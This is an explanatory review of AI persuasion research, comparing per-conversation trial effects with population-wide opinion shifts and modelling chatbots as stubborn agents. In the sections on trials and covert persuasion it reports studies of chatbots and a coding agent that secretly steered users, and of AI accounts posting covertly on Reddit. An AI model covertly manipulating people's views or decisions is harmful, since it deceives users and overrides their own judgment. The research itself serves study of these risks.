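# Measuring AI persuasion by its effect on a whole population: evidence from models with stubborn agents

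## Two ways to measure persuasion: one conversation and a whole population

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, at present mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe or do. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on individuals. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes how researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot and then check how far their views have moved compared with a control group. They report the change in points per conversation.

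Opinion dynamics, an older field spanning sociology, mathematics and physics, studies how opinions in a group change as its members influence one another. Researchers model simplified populations, sometimes with a few members whose views never change, and work out where the group's opinions end up. People who worry about persuasive AI usually have an electorate or a country in mind, and it isn't obvious how to work out the effect on a group that size from the number of points one conversation shifts a person's opinion.

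### One user and her friends

In an imagined case, Anna, Ben and Carla each rate their agreement with a proposed congestion charge at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Anna talks to a chatbot that argues for the charge, and her rating rises to 45. A researcher who asks her immediately afterwards records a shift of five points.

That evening the three friends talk it over. Ben and Carla like some of the arguments and move to 41, but they also argue back, and Anna slips to 43. If the researcher asks Anna again, two fifths of the effect will seem to have faded. But Anna is still up three points, and Ben and Carla, who never used the chatbot, are up one each, so the total change is still the five points the chatbot first produced in Anna.

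The sums are neat only because of the numbers chosen. Carla might know a great deal about bus fares and talk Anna all the way back to 40. Ben might resent hearing a chatbot's arguments second-hand and drop to 30, which would leave the group's average below its starting point. In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) call this kind of backfiring influence distancing, or the boomerang effect. If Anna instead returned to the chatbot every day, went back up to 45 each time and repeated the argument to her friends, the total would keep growing.

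Experiments with people suggest that conversation can both spread and undo persuasion. *No Need to Watch* (Druckman, Levendusky and McLain, 2017) showed that partisan media can affect people who did not watch it, through discussion with people who did. *Framing and Deliberation* (Druckman and Nelson, 2003) found that conversations with conflicting perspectives eliminated the effect of elites' framing of an issue, while those with only common perspectives left it intact.

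A chatbot may also change how Anna talks, whether or not it changes what she thinks. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people discussed economic growth and the environment with a chatbot, and then with a research assistant who followed a script and disagreed with them. Some participants used a chatbot that endorsed whatever they said, and others used a balanced one. The two groups changed their stance about equally often after the chatbot (33% and 31%), but the endorsed group expressed agreement with their human partner in 49% of the coded exchanges, against 39% for the balanced group. The study is small, and every participant faced the same scripted opponent, so the size of the gap deserves little weight. It still gives an example of a change that could matter a good deal for the friends and that asking Anna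 her stance before and after the chat would miss.

### The two measures

The per-conversation shift is the average change in opinion among people who talked to the AI, compared with a control group, measured soon afterwards. In a typical example, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated a UK policy stance on three 0–100 items, had a text conversation lasting a median of 14 minutes, and rated the stance again. Control participants chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' mean agreement afterwards, adjusted for their initial ratings. In effect, this compares two situations that differ in a single conversation, where Anna has the same friends but has either a persuasive chat or a neutral one.

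The population shift is a population's average long-run opinion when some people use the AI, minus its average without the AI. In both cases, people talk to one another until their opinions settle. The averages include everyone, even people who never talked to the AI.

In the story of the three friends, the per-conversation shift is 5 points and the population shift, if opinions stop changing after that one evening, is about 1.7. The population shift is smaller because only one friend in three used the chatbot. The group's average would have risen by 1.7 points even if the friends had never spoken, so the gap does not mean that discussion weakened the chatbot's effect. Reach, the share of people who use the chatbot, directly affects the population shift but not the per-conversation shift. Simon argues that reach is the harder part, because persuading someone who is already listening is easy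 compared with getting their attention.

People in the population without the AI still hear persuasion from campaigners, newspapers and each other. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise say that estimating net societal impact from per-conversation effects requires knowing for whom, and how often, AI displaces other persuasion. They leave that to future work.

### What a randomised trial leaves out

Random assignment makes the treated and control groups alike on average, so a later difference between them reflects the treatment. The standard analysis also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. In the notation of *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2017), Zᵢ is 1 if person i gets the treatment and 0 if not, and under SUTVA the person's outcome is Yᵢ(Zᵢ). Each person has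 two possible outcomes, and the effect on that person is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Without the assumption, the outcome depends on everybody's assignment. In a group of three friends, Anna then has eight possible outcomes, one for each combination of who talks to the chatbot, so there is no single "effect of the chatbot on Anna".

How much this distorts the result depends on who is in the trial. Suppose Ben is in the control group, and the researcher interviews everyone after the evening's discussion. Anna is at 43 and Ben at 41, so the measured effect is two points, even though the chatbot has raised them both. The measured effect is smaller when the change spreads more readily to the control group. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes this as a routine problem in experiments on social platforms, where treated users share what they have seen with users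 in the control group. It suggests assigning whole clusters of users to the same group, choosing clusters with few ties to the outside.

Trials of AI persuasion mostly avoid this problem. Participants join individually through an online panel and give their answers minutes after the conversation, so a control participant is unlikely to have heard anything from a treated one. The assumption is therefore close to true, and the per-conversation shift can be trusted as an estimate of the effect of one conversation. But multiplying that shift by the number of users to predict the effect on a country assumes there is no spillover, which is any effect of the AI on people who did not talk to it, passed on by people who did. It also assumes that what friends say in reply has no effect on the users.

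Following participants for longer only partly helps. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again after several months and found that most of the effect was gone. Such a survey can't show whether people forgot the arguments or were persuaded back by their friends, and it doesn't measure any influence they had on those friends.

Epidemiologists have worked on the same difficulty for over a century, because a vaccine also protects people who never receive it. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, compares two populations. In population A some people get the vaccine, and in population B nobody does. The indirect effect is the difference in outcomes between unvaccinated people in A and unvaccinated people in B. The overall effect is the difference between the average outcomes in A and B. If the treatment is a chatbot instead of a vaccine, the indirect effect is spillover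 and the overall effect is the population shift, provided the researcher waits until opinions have settled. If everyone in A uses the chatbot, the overall effect becomes what *Exploiting Neighborhood Interference with Low Order Interactions under Unit Randomized Design* (2022) calls the total treatment effect, which is the outcome when everyone gets the treatment minus the outcome when no one does.

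The parallel has a limit. Unvaccinated neighbours cannot take a vaccination back, whereas Ben and Carla can argue Anna out of her new opinion.

### Stubborn agents

Researchers can't observe the same country both with and without a chatbot, so much of the work on population shifts uses models. A modeller represents each person as an agent with an opinion, which may be a number on a scale or a yes or no, and decides which agents hear which others. An update rule determines an ordinary agent's next opinion from its current one and what it hears. A stubborn agent influences others but never changes its own opinion. Stubborn agents are also called zealots or committed agents, and Starnini and colleagues note that modellers have used them to represent charismatic leaders and media signals. Some models treat stubbornness as a matter of degree, with a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly an agent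 holds to its initial view. *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026) instead treats bots as a separate class of agent. Calling an agent stubborn doesn't imply that its opinion is wrong.

A deployed AI resembles a stubborn agent because it can influence people without being influenced by them. Anna and Ben may each shift the other's view when they argue, but if Anna argues with a chatbot instructed to defend the congestion charge, it will still defend the charge to the next user, however good her objections are. It can also talk to a very large number of people at once without tiring. Tirelessness is perhaps the least important of these differences, since Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of fatigue in their human persuaders either, even over many back-to-back conversations. The difference in volume was much clearer. Elite debaters in that study took about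 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once.

An AI can play this role without arguing for anything. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied language models that polish or explain the posts people write to each other. In the simplest version of their model, readers perceive a weighted mix of the author's real opinion and a fixed opinion towards which the AI pulls every post. This is mathematically the same as giving each user an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes.

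That mix also weakens the comparison with a stubborn agent, because part of the AI's output comes from the user. A chatbot that mostly agrees with people is even less like a stubborn agent. It has no position of its own, and if it influences people at all, it may push supporters and opponents in opposite directions.

The assumption that an AI's opinion is fixed also fails because someone can change the AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a pro-life slant in how Grok, the chatbot on the social platform X, explains posts about abortion, and traced it to one guideline that X had supplied. By editing such a guideline, an operator can change the position that every user encounters at once, which no human zealot could do. So an AI's owner may be able to change its position even when its users cannot. Modeling the AI's opinion as permanently fixed works best when an operator has told it to argue for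 a particular position, and only while that instruction remains in place.

### Sign reversal, rank reversal and fragmentation

Once other people's reactions count, the two measures can come apart in several ways that are easy to run together.

Sign reversal means that a persuader moves tested individuals one way and the population's long-run average the other way. Rank reversal means that, of two persuaders, the one with the larger effect on individuals has the smaller effect on the population. Fragmentation means that a population that would otherwise have agreed ends up divided. Any of these can occur without the others. The invented figures below illustrate this for two AI models, A and B, with the same number of users.

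| Invented case | Model A: per conversation → population | Model B: per conversation → population |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in size only | +6 → +12 | +3 → +6 |
| Sign reversal | +6 → −4 | +3 → −2 |
| Rank reversal | +6 → +1 | +3 → +4 |
| Fragmentation | +6 → +4, in two hostile camps | +3 → +2, in broad agreement |

Suppose a company tests both models on individuals and wants to release the less influential one. If the two measures differ only in size, the company is right to choose B, although a fixed safety limit of, say, ten points would wrongly let A through. If the measures rank the models in opposite orders, the company chooses the wrong model, and testing more individuals would only make it more confident in that choice.

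In the version of sign reversal shown here, A is still the more influential model, but the company would be watching for a drift towards the chatbot's position while opinion moved away from it. With fragmentation, the company ranks the averages correctly but misses what is probably the more serious difference between the two models.

The figures hold the number of users equal because a weak persuader with a hundred times the audience can easily have a larger total effect than a strong one, even if people don't influence each other.

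### Why the average is not enough

The population shift is still a difference between two averages, and very different populations can have the same average. On a scale from 0 to 10, the mean is 5 if everyone is at 5, and also if half the population is at 0 and half at 10. Starnini and colleagues give a measure of spread, the standard deviation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which is 0 for the first population and 1 for the second. Similarly, if an agreeable chatbot in an ordinary trial moves supporters of a policy up by five points and an equal number of opponents down by five, the per-conversation shift is zero, and a researcher who reports only that figure will conclude that the chatbot persuades nobody.

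*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) gives a less extreme example. It simulated 80 AI agents arguing against the majority view among 200 human-like agents. When the topic was feminism, most agents who stopped supporting it became uncommitted rather than opposed. If support counts as +1, uncommitted as 0 and opposition as −1, twenty supporters becoming uncommitted lowers the average as much as ten becoming opponents. The average therefore doesn't show whether the population has gained twenty people who might still be persuaded either way or ten opponents.

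Ideally, then, a modeller would report the long-run distribution, which is how opinions are spread across the population once the dynamics have settled or, in models with an element of chance, how often each split occurs. For example, a simulated town might always end in unanimity, with everyone in favour in half of the runs and everyone against in the other half. Average support is 50%, although no run ends with support at that level. If an AI raises the share of runs that end in favour to 70%, the population shift is 20 points, but every run still ends in unanimity and the AI has changed only the probability of each outcome.

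## Trials of AI persuasion with individual people

When someone agrees to a text conversation about a political issue, a current AI model usually changes their opinion more than a skilled human would. Trials with individuals support this about as firmly as any finding in the field. They provide much less evidence on how often such conversations happen outside a study, and almost none on how participants then influence their friends' opinions.

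### AI models against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, either an AI model or a human tried to persuade the participant to adopt one of ten positions on UK policy. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. They also made an effort to find humans who might be more persuasive than the AI.

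| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

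The AI models averaged about 13 points. The tournament had 1,154 entrants, and the debaters included four world champions. Everyone except the random workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Even so, the most persuasive individual in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, below the AI average.

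The AI's lead over humans was larger among people who were initially less favourable. It was 8.7 points among participants at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Some of this difference is probably a ceiling effect, since someone who already rates a policy at 90 can't go up by 13. The initially less favourable people are also the most likely to hear objections afterwards, if their friends think as they do.

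All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. This is a serious gap in the evidence for a population shift, because the people who argue with a chatbot user in daily life are friends and relatives, and a debating champion's effect on a stranger is a poor guide to theirs.

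### More claims in less time

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. In the second experiment, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and limited its messages to roughly the length of the debaters' messages. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned from it each fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by only about 7.

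Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, on a logarithmic scale where each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount. The disappointing coaching result fits this pattern. Coached debaters made about 50% more claims than before. If cutting the AI's claims to a third reduced its effect by about 4 points, the logarithmic scale implies that the debaters should have gained about 1.6. They gained 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

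Slowing the AI also changed the length of its responses and the claims it made, so that experiment alone can't show which of the three changes matters. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, helps separate them. Asking the AI to be brief halved its word count and cut its claims by about a third without detectably weakening its effect. Telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument weakened the effect sharply.

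Telling a model to rely on information doesn't reliably make it more persuasive, even if information is what usually works. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave several models the information-heavy instructions that had worked best in earlier research. The instructions made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-4.1's effect dropped from 17.1 points to 12.7.

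Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

If the AI leads because it makes more claims, some of that lead may disappear when users talk to other people. A user is unlikely to repeat 37 claims to a friend. The friend would hear a few of them at human speed, and at that speed the AI was no better than a well-prepared debater. People may also be selective about what they repeat. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that talking people out of a conspiracy theory had a large effect on the mock social media posts they wrote, while talking them into one had little effect.

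### From opinions to donations

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI, to a professional fundraiser or, in the control group, to an AI about something unrelated. The 18 fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, participants gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a fundraiser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

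Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that people may decide quite differently about larger donations. That seems right. The experiment shows that the AI can affect more than survey answers, but participants had received the money minutes earlier and could lose at most a pound.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues use it to warn that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that the information-dense conversations that work best on opinions are less effective at getting people to act. A company comparing two models could therefore rank them differently depending on whether it measured attitudes or behaviour, even before accounting for how friends influence each other.

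### How long the effect lasts

Most of the effect fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed 2,782 participants after five to ten months. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

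These figures suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14% of the effect left after five months, whereas only about 1% would be left if 40% survived each month. The comparison is rough because the models and topics differed.

How much of the effect appears to last also depends on the survey question. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state tuition fees at state colleges. The share of participants who supported this rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still up by about 5 points five weeks later, so a little under 40% of the effect remained. On an index that averaged three questions with five possible answers each, 57% remained. A yes-or-no measure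 counts only people who cross into support, so it can miss a lasting move from strong to mild opposition.

A conversation might also make people less confident in their opinions without changing the opinions themselves. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that AI conversations lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, and finds no sign that they could raise it. If less confident people are easier for their friends to sway, this drop in confidence could affect a population in a way that a survey of opinions alone would not detect.

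These decay rates describe what happens after the persuasion stops. For people who use a chatbot every week, each conversation might renew the effect before it fades. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the things researchers still need to test.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The closest thing to such a test is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation.

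Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The overt and covert groups differed in more than whether the persuasion was hidden, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of hiding it. Everyone assigned to the overt conversation was meant to have a whole conversation about the policy. In the covert group, someone who used the chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets might never have seen an argument about economics, and the average of 0.034 includes such people. For illustration, if one person in ten had raised the topic, an effect of 0.34 on each of them would produce the same average. The setting differed too, since people who see an argument in the middle of another task are also paying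 attention to the task. The overt conversation came at the end, while the effect of a covert argument in the second week had six weeks to fade.

Openness is probably the least important of these differences. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Hidden influence can also be very strong when people can't avoid it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI coding agent that secretly favoured one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip, at each of several decisions. The specialists went with the favoured option on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent was working on the same decisions that the researchers measured, so the specialists encountered its influence every time.

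Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This argument is convincing about how many people AI persuasion would reach, and eight weeks of ordinary use is a far more realistic test than a paid conversation.

However, the gap between 1 point and 21 points is not evidence about social spread, because both figures are effects on people who used the chatbots. The experiment could have produced the same two numbers if participants had each won over several friends, or irritated them into taking the opposite view. The numbers also don't show whether friends talked the covert group out of its new opinions. Most of those friends presumably had no covert chatbot of their own. If everyone in a country used one, friends would be drifting in the same direction and might resist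 less.

### Multiplying the effect by reach and cost

The 2025 framework by Chen and colleagues also accounts for whether a message reaches people. It builds on an older idea in political science that a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Ordinary trials measure only acceptance, because researchers pay participants to receive the message. Chen and colleagues divided the cost of reaching one person by the message's effect on that person to get the cost per persuaded voter. They then bought some advertisements to find out what reaching people costs.

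| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook-style (Meta) ad inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Recruitment through a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Conventional video ad on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The chatbots look cheaper than video ads, but this depends almost entirely on how much the video's effect is assumed to shrink outside the experiment. In the survey experiment, both the chatbot and a human video still had an effect of about 5 points after five weeks. Chen and colleagues cut the video's effect to 1% of its size, because viewers at home pay less attention than paid participants. That was the lowest of the estimates they collected from 12 experts. The median estimate, 14%, would make the video ads cost about $7 per persuaded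 voter, and at a little over 2% they would cost the same as the cheapest chatbot. Chen and colleagues did not reduce the chatbots' effect, and they acknowledge that this may favor the chatbots.

Getting people to take part was also hard. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The estimate for a national campaign multiplies three numbers:

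votes gained = people who see the ad × share who chat × effect on each

For half of all American adults, this is 130 million × 0.88% × 5%, or about 57,000 votes.

The effect term has probably grown since then. The 2025 study found no consistent difference between chatbots and real campaign ads. But when Chen, Kalla and Le tested newer models on the immigration question, the models raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for the human video. However, better arguments don't necessarily make more people click on an advertisement.

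The formula sets spillover to zero. The 5-point figure comes from a survey five weeks later, so it may already include some effect of friends arguing back, but it leaves out any effect the users had on their friends' opinions.

Suppose instead that, for every two voters the chatbot persuades, one of their friends is persuaded too. The cost per vote then falls from $74 to about $49. If that friend moves the other way, it rises to $148. Video ads also affect viewers' friends, and the size of that effect may differ from the chatbot's. A campaign that compared the methods only by their direct effects could therefore choose the one that gains fewer votes per dollar overall.

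### Why so little persuasion is visible outside studies

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds almost no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world and concludes that success in studies does not translate to it. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly, and the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Covert influence operations have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

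Much of this evidence concerns AI-generated advertisements and influence operations rather than conversations like those in the trials. In the *Levers* study, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static AI-written message. The influence operations mostly failed to get anyone to read their posts.

The nearest real-world equivalent is text messaging by chatbots, which several campaigns tried. According to Tadepalli, 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If every reply had led to the full 13-point shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, average opinion among the targeted voters would have moved by about 0.2 points. If only the long exchanges had produced that shift, it would have moved by a few hundredths of a point. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that campaigns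 also used the technology to hear from more voters, so persuasion was not always the aim.

So few people reply that we should not expect a visible effect even if the trials are exactly right. Tadepalli therefore has a good case that AI conversations have not yet moved elections much, but a weaker case that they fail to persuade the people who have them. His own explanation is similar. Study participants have volunteered their attention, and he suspects that they also don't hold their views very strongly.

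People may also avoid conversations they know are meant to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the US and the UK considered persuasive outreach less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom. Such outreach also made people in the UK less willing to take part. The US result was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

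Linch describes one live experiment that points the other way. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users for changing people's minds, higher than in an earlier, controlled OpenAI test, where human raters put the same model's written arguments at about the 78th percentile. But people on the forum had asked to have their views challenged, so the accounts largely didn't have to compete for attention. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects, and places current AI somewhere between a median person and a median professional at persuasion in the broad sense.

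Unlike any of the trials described here, election totals would reflect a real shift across the population. But polls that miss by four points are far too imprecise to show what the result would have been without AI.

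## Models in which stubborn agents pull a group toward their view

Researchers can run a model with and without AI, which they can't do with an election, but the population shift the model predicts depends on its rule for how people update their opinions. In the oldest rules, people either average the opinions they hear or copy someone else's.

### Averaging

Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace the averaging rule to two people with different aims. The social psychologist John French wanted to measure how much power each member has over a group's eventual opinion. The statistician Morris DeGroot, whose name the model usually carries, wanted a simple way for experts to pool their probability estimates. In each round, every person i moves to a weighted average of the current opinions:

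xᵢ(next) = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

Here xⱼ is person j's opinion and wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that i gives to j. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, and people usually give some attention to their own opinion. If everyone influences everyone else, at least indirectly, the group normally comes to agree on a weighted average of its starting opinions. In the tutorial's example, three people stand in a line and give equal weight to themselves and each neighbour. The middle person's starting opinion has a weight of 3/7 in the final one, and the other two have weights of 2/7 each.

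A stubborn agent gives all its attention to itself, so its opinion never changes. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla all start at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round, Ben and Carla move to the average of the three friends' opinions. Anna gives that average 90% of her attention and gives the other 10% to a stubborn chatbot that stays at 1. After one round Anna is at 0.46, while Ben and Carla are still at 0.4. In the second round Ben and Carla move to the new average, 0.42. The distance between the group's average and 1 shrinks by a thirtieth every round, which halves it about every 20 rounds, so all three friends' opinions approach 1.

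The same thing happens in any group where the stubborn agent's influence reaches everyone, directly or through others. Each person's gap is the distance between their opinion and the stubborn agent's. A person's new gap is at most a weighted average of the gaps of those they listen to, so the largest gap can't grow. Anyone who listens to the stubborn agent directly averages in a gap of zero, so their new gap is below the old maximum. The gaps of people who listen to them fall below it a round later, and so on through the group. Once the influence has reached everybody, the largest gap has shrunk by some fixed fraction, and the process repeats. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, prove that the stubborn agent needs only one direct listener for this to happen, provided the ordinary agents all influence one another directly or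 indirectly. They also prove a version in which people see only each other's yes-or-no choices, which reflect their opinions with some randomness.

In this model, a stubborn agent's persuasiveness affects how fast the population shifts, but not how far it eventually shifts. An AI with 5% of everybody's attention moves a population at 0.4 by 0.03 in the first round, and one with 0.1% moves it by 0.0006. Both eventually move it to 1, but the remaining gap halves in about 14 rounds with the first AI and about 690 with the second. If a round is a week, 690 rounds is 13 years, and many other things will have happened to the population by then.

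Real populations don't end in complete agreement. Robert Abelson, who studied a continuous-time version of the model, asked "what on earth one must assume" to produce a lasting division. One answer is to add a second stubborn agent with a different opinion. Someone who gives equal weight to their own opinion and to those of two stubborn agents at opposite ends of the scale settles halfway between the two agents, whatever opinion that person started with. Baumann, Sokolov and Tyloo (2019), in *A Laplacian Approach to Stubborn Agents and their Role in Opinion Formation*, found that two opposed stubborn agents leave everyone else's opinions spread out between theirs, and that the spread is wider in networks with pronounced communities.

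### Attachment to a starting opinion

People may also disagree because they never entirely give up the opinion they started with. In the model of Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, whatever shaped a person's first opinion goes on acting on them while they listen to others:

xᵢ(next) = λᵢsᵢ + (1 − λᵢ) × (weighted average of the opinions i hears)

The starting opinion is sᵢ, and λᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it keeps. If λ is 0 for everybody, this is DeGroot's model. Someone with a λ of 1 is a stubborn agent. (Proskurnikov and Tempo use λ for the opposite quantity, a person's openness to others.)

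Opinions settle when another round would change nothing. In matrix form, with Λ holding everyone's λ on its diagonal and W holding the attention shares, the settled opinions are

x* = [I − (I − Λ)W]⁻¹ Λs

*Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion* (Abebe, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) gives a more intuitive reading of this formula as a random walk. The walk starts at Anna. With probability λ, it stops there and records her starting opinion. Otherwise, it moves to someone she listens to, picked in proportion to the attention she gives them, and repeats the process there. Anna's long-run opinion is the average of the opinions recorded over many such walks. A walk that reaches a stubborn agent always stops there, so an AI's weight in Anna's long-run opinion is the share of her walks that end at the AI, including those that reach it through Ben.

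According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, experiments with small and medium-sized groups support the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The model is therefore a reasonable first choice for three friends or a committee, but applying it to a country means extrapolating far beyond the group sizes in those experiments.

### Similar first effects, different outcomes

Suppose everybody in a large population starts at 0.4 and gives weight λ to that opinion. Of the remaining attention, a share w goes to an AI fixed at 1, and the rest goes to other people. Since everyone is alike, they all move together, and one equation describes them:

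x(next) = 0.4λ + (1 − λ)[w + (1 − w)x]

Setting x(next) equal to x and solving gives the long-run opinion:

x* = [0.4λ + (1 − λ)w] / [λ + (1 − λ)w]

Without the AI everyone would stay at 0.4, so the population shift is x* − 0.4. Dividing it by the shift from the first exposure alone gives the amplification ratio, which in this example is 1 / [λ + (1 − λ)w]. With w at 0.05, the results are:

| Weight on starting opinion (λ) | First-round shift | Long-run shift | Amplification ratio | Rounds to reach 90% of the long-run shift |
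|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.600 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.186 | 6.9 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 0.021 | 0.063 | 3.0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 1.9 | 4 |

The populations with λ at 0.1 and 0.3 respond almost equally at first, with shifts of 0.027 and 0.021, but in the long run the population with λ at 0.1 moves three times as far. In the random walk with λ at 0.3, each step has a 30% chance of stopping at somebody's starting opinion and a 3.5% chance of reaching the AI, so about 10% of walks end at the AI. With λ at 0.1, the chances are 10% and 4.5%, and about 31% of walks end there. Lowering λ only slightly raises the chance of reaching the AI on each step, but it makes walks last much longer.

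The first-round shifts can even be identical. If w is 0.1 and λ is 0.65, the first-round shift is again 0.021, but the long-run shift is 0.031 instead of 0.063. A trial that records one response to one exposure measures only the product of w and 1 − λ. It can't distinguish between an AI that open-minded people pay little attention to and one that people set in their ways pay more attention to.

Running the trial for longer wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose only Anna has the AI, and she has no noticeable effect on a large population that stays at 0.4. With λ at 0.3, she moves to 0.421 in the first round and stays there, because her friends' views don't change. The population shift of 0.063 appears only when her friends have the AI too. Even after a hundred rounds, the trial would correctly measure Anna's own shift, but that is a third of the shift when everyone has the AI.

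The amplification in this example comes from repeated exposure to the AI, with no unexposed people to pull opinions the other way, rather than from discussion itself. If each person interacted only with the chatbot, and gave their own latest opinion the weight they now give other people's, the equation and every number in the table would be the same. Other people's opinions carry the effect of earlier exposures into the next round. If the AI were removed, everyone would drift back to 0.4.

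The values of λ and w are invented, so the table can't be used to estimate the size of any real effect. But it suggests that if AI conversations lower λ by making people less confident in their opinions, that could matter more than a better argument.

### Copying, with stubborn agents on both sides

The voter model describes opinions that are either yes or no. At each step, one randomly chosen person copies the opinion of another randomly chosen person. Without outside influence, a finite population always ends in unanimity. If everyone has the same number of contacts and 40% start in favour, the population ends unanimously in favour in 40% of runs.

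*Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) credits the physicist Mauro Mobilia with introducing stubborn agents in a 2003 paper. A single stubborn agent in a voter model decides the outcome, because unanimous agreement with it is the only state the population can't leave. Yildiz and colleagues (2013) studied where in a network to place stubborn agents for the greatest effect. With stubborn agents on both sides, neither opinion can win permanently, and the population keeps fluctuating.

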